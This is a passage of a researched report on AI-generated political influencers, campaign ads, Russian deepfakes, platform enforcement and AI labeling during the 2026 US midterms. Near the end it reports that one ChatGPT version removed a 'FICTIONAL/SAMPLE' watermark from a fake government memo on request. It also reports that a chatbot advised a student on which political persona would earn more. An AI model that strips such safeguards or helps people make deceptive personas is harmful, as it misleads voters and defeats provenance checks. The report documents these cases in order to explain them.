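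Andrew Yoon of CivAI told the Times that the operators were "trying to spread political messages" and that posting so many videos "seems geared to give a false sense of a majority opinion".

Yoon may be right about the effect on someone who sees many of these videos. But the number of videos is weak evidence of intent, because businesses also flood social media for commercial reasons. Companies like SideShift work on the principle that hundreds of similar cheap posts are more likely to produce a viral hit than one expensive post by a famous influencer. A spammer who wanted only followers would have the same reason to post so much.

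Yoon and Schiff may also disagree less than they seem to, because Schiff was describing the motives of many operators and Yoon was interpreting a large number of videos. Hundreds of people who each wanted followers could create a false impression of a majority without any of them intending to.

The operators' behaviour after the election might have helped distinguish between the two explanations. A campaign would have little reason to keep paying after 3 November, whereas a spammer would move on to whatever was popular next. But TikTok was already removing the accounts in April, so that test is probably no longer possible.

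### An experiment

The suggestion that the accounts were an experiment has the least evidence. An academic team testing how people respond to avatars would normally vary one feature at a time, keep records and eventually publish. A marketing company might run a similar test to impress customers without ever disclosing it publicly.

Only one of the 304 accounts changed its avatar six times. Its operator may have been testing faces, but a spammer could run the same test. No researcher or company has claimed the accounts. Academic work often takes more than a year to publish, so a study could still appear, but it would be more likely to explain one cluster of accounts than all of them.

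### Why bad English and shared faces don't identify anyone

The accounts' broken English suggests that some operators were not fluent, and their shared captions and characters show copying. Even together, these signs don't establish that a foreign organisation ran all the accounts, as cases in which investigators had better information show.

In November 2025, X introduced a feature that shows where an account is based. *Elon Musk might have just accidentally revealed that a lot of MAGA* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that many popular MAGA accounts turned out to be in South Asia, Africa and Eastern Europe. One account named after Trump's son Barron had more than 580,000 followers and gave its location as "Mar A Lago", Trump's Florida home, but X placed it in Eastern Europe, outside the EU. Its owner replied that he was "one guy who loves this country". An Ivanka Trump fan account with more than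 a million followers was apparently in Nigeria, according to *A new X update is pulling back the curtain on MAGA influencers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

The locations X showed were not always right. Travel and software that hides a user's location can cause errors. X listed the American YouTuber Hank Green as being in Japan. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, also found people spreading fake screenshots that made American accounts look foreign.

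Even a correct location shows only which country an account is run from. Quiroz-Gutierrez found no evidence linking the newly exposed accounts to foreign states, and Ortutay thought many were probably run for money. Some of that money may come from X, which shares revenue with large accounts, as Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (2025) points out. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian speaker who posed as an American patriot on Telegram for five years. The security firm concluded that he was working alone and was probably after money.

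Some accounts on X were linked to each other by much stronger evidence than most of those on TikTok. The Insider's *Networks of MAGA bots posing as Americans and featuring AI errors* describes five groups that a project called Bot Blocker identified. The largest had more than 200 accounts and was based in Vietnam, although nearly all of its members claimed to live in Boston. Many also shared a birth year or an exact date of birth. Unrelated people are unlikely to invent the same birthday and city, so it is reasonable to conclude that a single operator ran this group. The Insider does not report whether anyone paid for the accounts.

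Bot Blocker also found more than 200 accounts that posed as attractive young women and asked people to comment if they loved "their country, family, and Jesus". These accounts used photographs of real women, but the TikTok avatars could have posted the same messages. This kind of appeal was evidently common before the Times began its count, and anyone could have copied it.

People also teach the method. ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025) describes a commercial network of more than 100 Facebook pages and groups, run from Sri Lanka, that spread anti-migrant messages in Britain. According to IBTimes UK's *The Rise of AI-Generated Hate*, the influencer behind it had an online academy that taught 2,500 students how to make money on Facebook. Pages with the same style and tactics might therefore belong to different former students who had never met.

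A shared name proves little about who runs a page. The BBC traced a page called "Britain Today" to Sri Lanka, but the Pakistani man whom the Bureau interviewed had also built a network of pages with that name, according to The Siasat Daily's *Pakistani Muslim earns millions of views spreading anti-Islam hate in UK*. The two operators may have worked together, or one may have copied the other. The Pakistani man said that he did not speak proper English and did not understand what his AI tools had written. His case has the same clues as the TikTok accounts, poor English and shared branding, but he told reporters that his motive was money.

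The closest parallel to the Times's count comes from Graphika, a company that analyses social networks. In July 2026, its report *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026) described more than 300 accounts and channels on YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, X and smaller sites. About half used a recurring cast of AI-generated commentators on world affairs, and most of the others impersonated real experts and journalists. Many discussed gold and silver as well as politics, and pro-China commentary was a recurring theme.

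Sadek and Turner thought that the accounts probably shared tools for making and promoting videos, and that some may have existed to earn money. But they could not identify the operators or confirm that the accounts belonged to one network. Although one AI-generated commentator appeared on 154 channels, this was not enough to show that a single operator ran them.

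## Was AI-made political content one-sided in 2026?

Neither the Times nor the researchers it consulted found left-leaning networks like the pro-Trump ones on TikTok. But in May, AFP reported in The Star that anti-Trump AI accounts were competing with the pro-Trump influencers for attention. One, a Facebook page, had pictures of a shabbily dressed Trump riding a tricycle on a littered street and running from a mob with swords.

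AFP's findings are consistent with the Times's. The tricycle picture is an absurd attack on a real man, and its maker doesn't have to pretend to be anyone, whereas the Times was looking for invented people posing as ordinary voters. AFP does not say how many anti-Trump accounts it saw, how many followers they had or who ran them. Both sides had AI-generated content, but investigators have found large numbers of invented supporters only for Trump.

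### An audience used to AI images

Hsu's article in The Star describes conservatives as "primed by the president and his circle" to accept memes, influencers and deepfakes. Trump averaged about 20 posts a day on Truth Social in the first part of 2026, many of them with AI-generated pictures, according to AFP's *‘Strategic distraction?’ Trump ramps up AI memes ahead of midterms*. In one weekend, his account showed him on horseback beside George Washington and a race car, looming over Greenland, and wearing gold armour as he loomed over warships. He deleted a picture of himself as Jesus Christ after a backlash.

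It is unclear how many of these posts come from Trump himself and how many from his staff. AFP reports that other parts of his administration and some of his rivals have adopted the style. Trump began posting AI-generated images before the avatar accounts appeared, and PolitiFact collected some that he had posted by September 2024. He also put at least one avatar on his own feed when he reposted the attack on Gavin Newsom.

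This shows that Trump's supporters had seen many AI images, but nobody has measured whether that made them more receptive to avatars. The avatars also work differently from those images, since people can enjoy a picture of Trump riding with George Washington without believing it, while the woman at the racetrack is meant to look real. Seeing obvious fakes every day might even make people better at spotting subtle ones.

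### Money and imitation

An operator who expects conservatives to pay more will make conservative avatars. The student behind Emily Hart made her conservative on a chatbot's advice, and his one liberal persona failed. Tani found a similar preference in a video business that used paid actors. One host there switched from attacking Trump to attacking Democrats after his earlier videos lost momentum.

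Nobody compared the earnings of similar accounts on each side in either of these two cases. The cases do show that some operators expected conservative content to do better. That expectation is enough to influence what they make, and it could lead to hundreds of pro-Trump avatars even if it is wrong.

Imitation could then enlarge a small difference. If pro-Trump clips attract slightly more followers than anti-Trump ones, each new operator looking for a format to copy will probably choose the pro-Trump one. This could produce hundreds of accounts on one side and very few on the other, even if the two audiences barely differ. The shared captions on TikTok show that copying was common. Pro-Trump operators also had a script to start from, since the accounts with stolen photographs had used almost the same appeal for followers on X in 2024.

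Imitation can't explain why the first successful accounts supported Trump. Either one of the other explanations is at least partly right, or the first operators chose him by chance.

### A search that began on one side

The Times set out to track pro-Trump posts, which biased its sample toward them, and TikTok's recommendations may have strengthened that bias. A reporter who watches many pro-Trump clips will probably see more of them in the For You feed and fewer left-leaning ones.

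Left-leaning avatars may also be harder to recognise. Reporters can find pro-Trump accounts by the hats and flags that operators use to attract Trump supporters, but a picture of a woman holding a coffee cup in Brooklyn has no obvious political meaning.

But the search probably doesn't explain everything. Conservative media and Republican officials had a strong reason to publicise a network of fake Democrats, especially after April, when the pro-Trump accounts were in the news. No comparable network had come to light by early December, so pro-Trump avatars probably really were more common, although nobody can say by how much.

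Even without such a network, there is evidence that both sides wanted this kind of help. Doublespeed's co-founder told the Times that both Democrats and Republicans had asked his company for political work. Bensinger and Thompson also reported on campaigns that a search limited to AI-generated faces would miss. Some left-leaning groups paid real people to play ordinary voters, and an unidentified nonprofit offered up to $1,500 for videos supporting "mail voting working correctly".

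### AI in campaign advertising

Researchers have better figures for campaign ads. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI. Sponsors had spent more than $137 million on them. The group had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

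Republican sponsors accounted for 81 per cent of the AI-generated ads and 88 per cent of the spending, or about $120 million. Democrats paid for 12 per cent of the ads, according to Greenwood (2026) in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. Independent candidates and issue groups paid for the rest. The Times published matching figures, quoted by Political Wire, a day after Wesleyan did, but they probably come from the same count and so don't confirm it.

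The Wesleyan Media Project finds AI ads by following news reports about them, searching for ads with AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals in the ads it already tracks, according to its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). AdImpact, an ad-monitoring company, supplies some cases and the spending estimates. When a coder suspects that an ad used AI, the team must confirm it before listing the ad.

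The group published three counts during the campaign, starting with Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* in May:

| Count | AI ads | Spending | Republican or conservative share of ads | Democratic or liberal share of ads | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
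| October | 220 | More than $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

The imbalance in spending grew late in the campaign. By September, Republican sponsors had spent about $66 million, or 83 per cent of the total. By October they had spent about $120 million, and they accounted for roughly 95 per cent of the increase in total spending. Some of that increase may come from older ads that the researchers had only just identified.

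### Could the ad count be misleading?

Republicans spent more on advertising in general, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. In the two weeks to 11 October, ads supporting Republican Senate candidates cost $267 million and ads supporting Democrats cost $196 million, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Republicans therefore had about 58 per cent of that spending, compared with 88 per cent of spending on AI ads. The comparison is rough because the 58 per cent figure covers only two weeks of Senate races.

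The count is also too low, as the researchers stress, and it may miss more ads from one party than from the other. Hardly anyone would notice AI replacing a stock shot of a handshake, but faked footage of an opponent speaking soon attracts reporters. If Democrats mostly used AI for shots like the handshake, the count would understate their share.

Missed ads alone can't explain a gap this wide. The October percentages correspond to about 178 Republican ads and 26 Democratic ones. For the parties to be equal, the researchers would have to have missed about 150 Democratic ads and no Republican ones. Hidden uses could still greatly change estimates of how often each party used AI in any form. The count is much stronger evidence about visible AI, including fabricated scenes of opponents.

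The best-known examples came from the Senate race in Texas between the Republican Ken Paxton and the Democrat James Talarico. One of Paxton's ads showed an AI-generated Talarico rewriting the Book of Genesis to make God "nonbinary". According to Dale Leal, the ad put remarks Talarico had made in an invented setting and showed a notice about AI after 20 seconds. A group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI ads mocking Talarico within several days, PolitiFact reports.

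Republicans also used AI against one another, so a high Republican share of AI ads doesn't mean an equally high share attacked Democrats. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* describes an ad that showed Representative Thomas Massie in a romance with two Democratic congresswomen. In a primary for lieutenant governor of Alabama, one candidate's ad featured an AI-generated raccoon that claimed to be the opponent's pet and to sleep in the opponent's bed.

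These ads were a small part of the campaign. Dale Leal notes that AdImpact put total political ad spending at more than $10 billion in October. The AI ads that Wesleyan found therefore made up a little over 1 per cent of it. Republicans, too, spent most of their money on conventional advertising.

### What Democrats said about using AI

Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026) reports that Democrats were largely avoiding AI-generated attack videos because they expected voters to punish Republicans for using them. One Democratic strategist said the party wanted to deliver its message "in a way that is true and honest".

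In one of his ads, Talarico walked through a warehouse full of televisions playing AI-generated attacks on him and said that "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". Another of his ads, about data centres, carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI". Democrats in Congress also wanted, if they won, to require ads to disclose their use of AI, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026).

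Democratic sponsors also used AI, spending about $11 million on AI ads by September, based on Wesleyan's percentages. PolitiFact found candidates of both parties using AI in the Texas primaries, and the Washington Examiner mentions criticism of Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat, for an ad that used AI to make her crowd look bigger. That misleads viewers, though it is different from making up an opponent's speech.

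Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, attributes the imbalance to the parties' attitudes towards AI. He told Rogelberg that campaigns worry about how their voters will react to a new tactic, and that Republican voters are more likely to respond neutrally or favourably to AI ads because their leaders have supported the industry. His explanation fits a survey that Greenwood cites, in which more Republican than Democratic consultants said they use AI every day.

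Poll results fit this explanation less well. In another survey reported by Greenwood, 95 per cent of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. If about half of those voters were Republicans, at least roughly nine in ten Republicans objected, even if everyone who didn't object was a Republican. Republican campaigns may have expected their voters to forgive such ads in practice, or expected the ads to work despite the objections.

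### The Russian celebrity deepfakes

A third kind of AI content appeared on X in early September: fake clips of Robert De Niro and other celebrities attacking Democrats. Some urged viewers to join a campaign called #AllDemocratsAreCriminals, according to the Bloomberg report quoted by Political Wire. Scores of other clips falsely accused Democratic candidates of corruption and other misconduct. The accounts posted clips with the logos of real news organisations, Meduza reports.

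Bot Blocker, the project that had also traced groups of fake MAGA accounts on X, attributed the celebrity clips to a Russian bot network called Matryoshka. In October, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, Democrats on their chambers' intelligence committees, told Politico that a classified US intelligence report described a Russian campaign that was using AI tools to undermine trust in individual candidates and in the election. Meduza's headline connects the report to the celebrity clips, but the lawmakers' remarks, as Meduza relays them, are about the wider campaign. The public evidence for who made the clips therefore comes mainly from Bot Blocker.

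Researchers attributed other videos to a second Russian network, Storm-1516, which has been linked to Russian military intelligence. On 20 October, videos on X falsely accused Talarico of sexual assault, and one post received more than 1.3 million views. Graphika, Alethea and researchers at Clemson University identified the network. Another video, styled as a newscast, attacked Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. It used the name and picture of Haya Akbik, a former intern of Brown's, who told the Associated Press that the claims attributed to her were "completely made up".

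*Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by MPR News, cites Darren Linvill of Clemson, who found that accounts sharing the new videos had also shared earlier material from Storm-1516. Nobody has published a similar link to a known operation for the pro-Trump avatars. Hany Farid, a deepfake researcher at Dartmouth College, concluded that AI had probably generated or altered both videos, though he called the one about Brown a "fairly low-tech fake". The Russian embassy did not immediately comment, and has previously denied interfering in US elections.

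Bots made the celebrity clips look far more popular than they were. Meduza, citing Bloomberg, writes that a clip could reach 200,000 views in its first hour and then stop gaining views. The posts drew almost no likes or reposts. A video with real viewers normally keeps gaining some views as people share it, and some of them respond. Hsu warned that bots may also have inflated engagement with the pro-Trump avatars, but the published figures are single totals, so outsiders can't check for the same sudden stop.

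All the clips described in these reports attacked Democrats. This may reflect Russian policy more than a preference between the parties, since Warner and Himes believed Russia could also target Republicans who support Ukraine.

### Three kinds of content compared

| | Pro-Trump avatar accounts | AI campaign ads | Russian celebrity deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Hidden; TikTok blames spammers | Known | Hidden; Bot Blocker blames a Russian network |
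| Person shown | Invented | Often a real politician | Real celebrities |
| Reach | Unpaid, as far as anyone knows | Paid | Unpaid posts, with bots adding views |
| Audience | Unknown | Partly known, from where the ads ran and what they cost | Unknown, with few signs of real viewers |
| Side it helped | Republicans, in the accounts counted | Mostly Republicans | Republicans, in the clips reported |
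| How investigators searched | Started from pro-Trump posts | Same method for both parties | Tracked pro-Russian bots |

The ads, celebrity clips and avatars all mostly favoured Republicans, but Republicans didn't necessarily make them all. Republican campaigns and their allies paid for most of the ads. Researchers blame Russia for the celebrity clips, and the avatars' operators are unknown and may not care about American politics. An avatar run by a student abroad could help the Republicans as much as one run by a supporter, but it wouldn't be evidence of how the party behaves.

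The evidence for an imbalance is strongest for the ads, because Wesleyan used the same method for both parties and could usually see who had paid. It is weaker for the avatars, because nobody has published an equally careful search for left-leaning accounts. The Russian clips are evidence about only one country's operation, since investigators who track pro-Russian bots would not expect to find American activists or spammers among them.

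This evidence doesn't show whether AI-made political content as a whole was one-sided. Nobody has counted the anti-Trump pages that AFP noticed, or the jokes and memes that ordinary users made about both parties. Coders for Purdue's deepfakes database record the hero and villain of each fake, so the lab could count how many of its 1,000 or so recent posts favoured each side. The result would still depend on which fakes had attracted journalists' attention.

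## What did TikTok, Meta and YouTube do?

TikTok, Meta and YouTube don't ban AI-generated people outright. An operator breaks their rules by hiding that a person is AI-generated, running accounts in bulk or misleading viewers about who runs them. One avatar account can involve all three violations, so a company that wants to remove it can often choose among several rules.

### TikTok

TikTok requires creators to label AI-generated content that shows realistic scenes or people (*Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content*, 2024). The company repeated the rule alongside its enforcement figures for early 2026, according to IT-Online. The accounts the Times reviewed did not disclose that their avatars were AI-generated, so they seem to have broken this rule.

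TikTok rewrote its guidelines in 2025. Briefly's *TikTok Updates Community Guidelines to Address AI Misinformation* quotes the company as banning content that is "misleading about matters of public importance" even when it is labelled as AI-generated.

TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023), an older edition of its rules, defined the other offences, though the wording may have changed since. Spam included accounts run in bulk or through unauthorised automation. A separate rule covered anyone who posed as a person who doesn't exist with "a demonstrated intent to mislead". A covert influence operation was an attempt to sway public opinion while misleading people about an account's identity, origin, location, popularity or purpose.

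A pro-Trump account whose operator pretends to be a woman in Texas could fit all three definitions. Whether it counts as an influence operation depends largely on whether the operator was trying to change minds. So when TikTok found that the 304 accounts were spam, it was partly judging motive.

The 2023 edition also banned creators from taking money to support or oppose a candidate. Trump was not a candidate in 2026, so a paid clip that only praised him might not have broken this rule. Another rule kept videos out of the For You feed if they used tricks such as "like-for-like" promises to gain followers. If that rule was still in force, it could have applied to the avatar that offered to follow anyone who commented.

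TikTok told the Times in April that it was "in the process of" removing the 304 accounts, The Star reports. Some had already disappeared, but The Star doesn't say whether TikTok or their owners had removed them, or when TikTok expected to finish. Without a public list of the accounts, outsiders can't check whether all of them came down or whether the same faces came back under new names.

TikTok has rules for operators who return. In a filing with California's attorney general, it says it bans accounts that get around its enforcement or break its rules repeatedly or severely.

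TikTok's enforcement totals are too broad to show what it did about AI-generated pro-Trump influencers. It acted against 86 million fake accounts worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, according to Nepali Times' *TikTok Q1 report*. It also removed about 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, according to Pakistan Press Foundation's *TikTok removes over 22 million videos in Pakistan for community guideline breaches*. Of those, 1.8 per cent, or about 3.2 million, involved edited or AI-generated media, but the total doesn't show how many were political.

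TikTok publishes more information when it finds a covert operation, and The Boston Globe (2024) reported that it might publish it soon after acting. Around the 2025 Philippine midterm elections, for example, TikTok announced that it had shut down three covert networks and removed more than a million fake or spam accounts. It said the networks had promoted "narratives favouring certain politicians", according to the South China Morning Post's *TikTok shuts down ‘covert influence networks’ targeting Philippines midterm elections*.

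TikTok is fairly open about such operations by the standards of its industry. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies online manipulation, singled it out for publishing detailed information about them. The centre also tested how well platforms resisted fake comments on advertisements. None appeared on TikTok, while Instagram received more than three times the expected number. But fake comments are a different problem from invented people posting their own videos.

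### Meta

In February, Meta (2026) set out its rules for the midterms. People who post photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio made or altered with digital tools must label it, and Meta "may apply penalties" if they don't. The company told the Times much the same thing in April, adding that AI-generated content can be hard to identify.

Meta's rule doesn't require people to label still images made with AI. A Meta help page gives a picture of someone riding a bull as an example of content that needs no label. Meta may add a label itself if its systems detect that AI made a picture. Jessica Foster was known mainly for pictures, and Emily Hart's account had photographs as well as videos.

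International Business Times UK's *Indian Student Behind Top MAGA Influencer Emily Hart Admits She's AI* is therefore too broad in stating that Instagram requires creators to disclose AI-generated content. Instagram may have required a label on Emily Hart's videos but did not require one on her photographs.

Both avatars conflicted more clearly with Meta's rules on identity. Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* bans people from misrepresenting who they are to deceive others, and lists misleading biographies and locations among the signs of this. Facebook is stricter than Instagram, since it can restrict or disable a personal account that represents a fictional character. Instagram doesn't ban invented characters in themselves, but an account could break its rules by presenting an invented soldier as real.

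Meta gave little explanation for removing the Emily Hart and Jessica Foster accounts. According to NDTV, Instagram removed Hart's account in February for "fraudulent" activity, and her Facebook page was taken down after WIRED's article in April. "Fraudulent" could refer to her false identity or to how her creator made money from it. Politis reports that Meta confirmed Foster's account had broken the platform's rules. The violation could have been her invented identity, her link to adult content or something else.

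Meta told the Times that users faced penalties for leaving out an AI label, but it had not published a clear account of what those penalties were. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's decisions about content, asked the company to explain them publicly. Meta replied on 8 May that it was still assessing whether it could do so, according to Khaled Mansour, one of the board's co-chairs, in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*.

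Meta can also stop an account from earning money. The board notes that content flagged as misinformation or clickbait may not be eligible for payment. But "If you support Trump, you just made a friend" contains no factual claim to flag as false. Since early 2025, Meta has relied on notes written by users instead of professional fact-checkers in the United States. A note appears only if contributors who usually disagree with each other approve it, so notes are better suited to correcting disputed facts than to exposing invented people.

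### YouTube

YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI-generated people, voices, places and events, according to Sadek and Turner. Most of the AI commentary videos they studied on YouTube carried a label. The company told the Times it was reviewing the channels with political avatars and terminating those that broke its rules on spam and deceptive practices, but it did not say how many it had terminated. Alethea had found nine accounts, but nobody has reported what happened to them.

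In May 2026, Google closed 157 YouTube channels linked to the United States that supported one American political party and criticised another, according to its list of influence operations. In that entry, Google didn't name the parties or the channels, or mention AI. Some of Alethea's nine accounts could be among the 157, but the only reason to think so is that the closures came within weeks of the Times article.

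Google normally leaves out the party's name. The same bulletin describes operations supporting "an Indian political party" and "a Spanish political party". The omission may help the company avoid accusations of bias, but it means American voters can't tell which side 157 deceptive channels were helping.

### What each ground for removal reveals

To remove an account as spam, a platform needs evidence of the account's behaviour, such as automated posting. To enforce a rule on AI labels, it has to be confident that a video is artificial, but it doesn't need to know who made it. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is harder to establish because investigators have to connect several accounts and show that false identities are central to what the accounts do.

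| Ground | What the platform looks for | What it usually publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | Bulk or automated accounts, fake engagement | A total for the quarter or half-year |
| Missing AI label | Realistic AI video or sound without a notice | At most, a total or percentage |
| False identity | A profile that misleads people about its owner | At most, a total |
| Coordinated inauthentic behaviour or covert influence operation | Linked accounts with false identities and efforts to avoid detection | A description of the case |

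Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) shows how much more the public can learn from a finding of coordinated inauthentic behaviour. One entry describes 35 accounts run from Iran, most of them on Instagram, whose operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities. The operators used North American internet addresses to hide their location. They ran political meme accounts, and their posts included criticism of Republicans. About 79,400 accounts followed the network's Instagram accounts. Meta reports that its own staff found the network.

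Another entry covers a Russian operation built around an invented think tank, the "International Burke Institute". Its AI-generated analysts spoke to the camera in videos, much like the pro-Trump avatars. The operation's Instagram accounts had only about 200 followers, yet Meta published the network's country of origin, methods and advertising spending. By contrast, the public got only a sentence or two about why Jessica Foster's account, which had more than a million followers, was gone.

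None of the cases in the report is a network of pro-Trump avatars. Meta may have found no such network, or it may have removed one without reporting it. Meta's policy is to share its findings "whenever possible", and its reports don't cover everything it removes.

These reports could include a network run for profit. An earlier version of the policy required that the operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate", but the current definition requires only false identities and sophisticated methods. A business with hundreds of avatars could therefore qualify, although one student with one character probably would not.

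The reason for a removal can also depend on which account an investigator examines. The Oversight Board reviewed an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa, which a supposed news page with 161,000 followers posted during the 2025 war between Israel and Iran. When the board asked about the page, Meta disabled the accounts of three of the page's administrators for different reasons, according to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*. One administrator had misrepresented their identity, another owned an account that Meta had already disabled, and the third had broken the spam policy by inflating engagement. Without the board's decision, the three removals would have appeared unrelated in Meta's totals.

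A platform can have good reasons to cite spam when it removes accounts. The evidence is simpler, so the accounts come down sooner, and the company doesn't have to accuse anyone of political manipulation. But outsiders then have to work out who was responsible. For example, YouTube closed 20 anti-Democrat channels for spam, and Semafor's reporters traced them to a business.

### X's suspensions

X reportedly suspended about 13,000 accounts in October 2026, more than 40 times as many as the Times had found on TikTok. It's impossible to tell from that number what the accounts posted, who ran them or whether anyone was watching. More is publicly known about a bot farm that X announced in August, and that case shows how misleading a large total can be.

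X said then that it had found a farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which 200 had posted in ways that could distort the American debate about AI and energy, according to Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. DiResta objects in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that X did not say what the rest were doing or how much attention the 200 received. Darren Linvill of Clemson University reconstructed part of the activity and found that it had almost no audience, but politicians were already describing it as 200,000 Chinese accounts stirring up opposition to data centres.

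Renée DiResta, who used to analyse such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, argues that platforms were once more open. In October 2022, just before Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter gave outside researchers the posts from six networks that had targeted that year's midterms, three of which it had linked to China and three to Iran. The researchers found that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets, or 84 per cent, had no likes.

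DiResta has an interest in this argument because she is defending the work of the observatory, which political pressure helped to close. But the 2022 figures support her. Twitter knew where the accounts had logged in, and the researchers could independently check whether anyone had paid attention to them. If TikTok had shared the posts from the 304 accounts in the same way, researchers could have worked out how many clips had an audience and how many operators seemed to be involved.

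### Did the platforms act only when asked?

Several removals followed questions from outside the companies. TikTok announced its review in response to the Times, and YouTube was still reviewing channels when it replied to the paper. Instagram removed Jessica Foster's account after it had been running for more than three months and several news organisations had written about her. In the Haifa case, six users reported the video nine times in total, but nobody at Meta reviewed it until the Oversight Board took it up.

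Instagram removed Emily Hart's account two months before WIRED told her story, and platforms may have removed many others before reporters found them. An avatar that is removed in its first week rarely makes the news, so the known cases are bound to include many that reporters found first. Those cases show that the platforms missed some large and fairly obvious accounts, but not what share of all such accounts they missed.

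The companies defend themselves by saying that the job is enormous and getting harder. This reasonably explains missing a single convincing clip. It is less persuasive for the 13 TikTok accounts that shared a biography with the same typing error, since finding them didn't require recognising an AI-generated face. Meta's own threat report concludes that investigators can still catch AI-assisted networks from their behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts, which operators find hard to hide completely.

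Publishing a list of removed accounts could also help operators learn what gave them away, and it could expose people whose accounts were removed by mistake. Mistakes are common at this scale. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok restored more than 8 million videos it had taken down, according to the Pakistan Press Foundation. A company could reduce these risks by sharing the list privately with researchers. Meta already publishes technical details about coordinated networks, and these help other investigators look for the same operators.

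### What changed before election day

Most of the changes Meta announced for the campaign concerned paid advertising. In June, it began adding information to advertisements when it detected that they had been made with other companies' AI tools. It also planned to block new political advertisements in the final week of the campaign, as it had in earlier elections. As far as anyone knows, the avatars reached people through ordinary posts, which neither measure covered.

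The Oversight Board had asked Meta for a broader, separate set of rules for AI-generated content, combining labels, disclosure and information about a file's origin. Meta declined in May. It told the board it was partly carrying out three other recommendations and exploring better detection and more durable watermarks, Mansour writes.

Meta now publishes its enforcement figures every six months instead of every three. It released the figures for the second half of 2025 in March 2026, in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If Meta keeps to that schedule, its figures for the last four months of the midterm campaign will come out around March 2027.

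## Why were the accounts hard to detect and label?

A platform has four ways to find out that a video shows an AI avatar: the uploader can disclose it, the file can contain a mark left by the software that made it, a program can analyse the picture or sound, or the account's behaviour can expose the operator. Operators who hid their use of avatars in 2026 did not disclose it, and they could often avoid detection through the file's mark without trying. Programs that analyse the picture did poorly in tests on political videos.

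### Disclosure by the uploader

Someone who posts a video can mark it as AI-generated, and viewers then see an AI label. This works whatever software made the video and requires no analysis by the platform, but it depends on the uploader's honesty. The big platforms require disclosure for realistic AI video, yet none of the accounts the Times reviewed disclosed that its avatar was AI-generated. An operator posing as a woman from Texas would reveal the pretence by disclosing it.

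Even an honest uploader may disclose the use of AI too late. An AFP report published by RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, describes a web developer in the Philippines who made a fake photograph "for fun" with Google's image generator. It got more than a million views across social media. He added "AI generated" to his post only after he saw how many people were sharing it, so copies that others had already saved would have lacked the label.

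### Provenance metadata and watermarks

*Provenance metadata* is information attached to a file that records how the file was made. The generator adds it when it creates the video, and a platform that reads it can apply an AI label automatically. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that calls its records Content Credentials.

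The Washington Post tested eight platforms by posting a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to each, according to the AI Incident Database. The file's credentials included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". No platform kept the credentials on the video or let users see them, and only YouTube showed any sign that the clip was artificial. Credentials are metadata stored alongside the picture, so a screen recording or re-encoded copy can lose them, and an operator may remove them without knowing they were there.

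Platforms also miss metadata that is still in the file. Meta AI marks its images with a field developed by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, while OpenAI and Google use C2PA's format. Instagram recognised some of Meta AI's images as AI-generated but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. The same picture of an avatar could therefore be labelled on one platform but not another.

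A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. Some are visible, like the Veo mark that PolitiFact noticed on videos of AI-generated soldiers. Others are patterns that people can't see but matching software can find. These can survive copying better than metadata. But usually only the company that added the pattern can read it, as Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. For example, OpenAI's detector won't necessarily recognise a mark from Google's Gemini.

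Visible watermarks are easier to remove. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that one version of ChatGPT would make a fake government memo only with a "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" watermark, but a faster version removed the watermark on request. OpenAI has since fixed this, but by October Gemini had stopped putting visible watermarks on its images.

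### How often platforms label AI posts

The publication Indicator has run two audits of how platforms label AI-generated content. The one it reported in October 2025 covered 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. TikTok labelled only the videos made with its own tool.

The second audit took place in March 2026, midway through the Times's count of accounts. The auditor made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67 per cent, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved since October.

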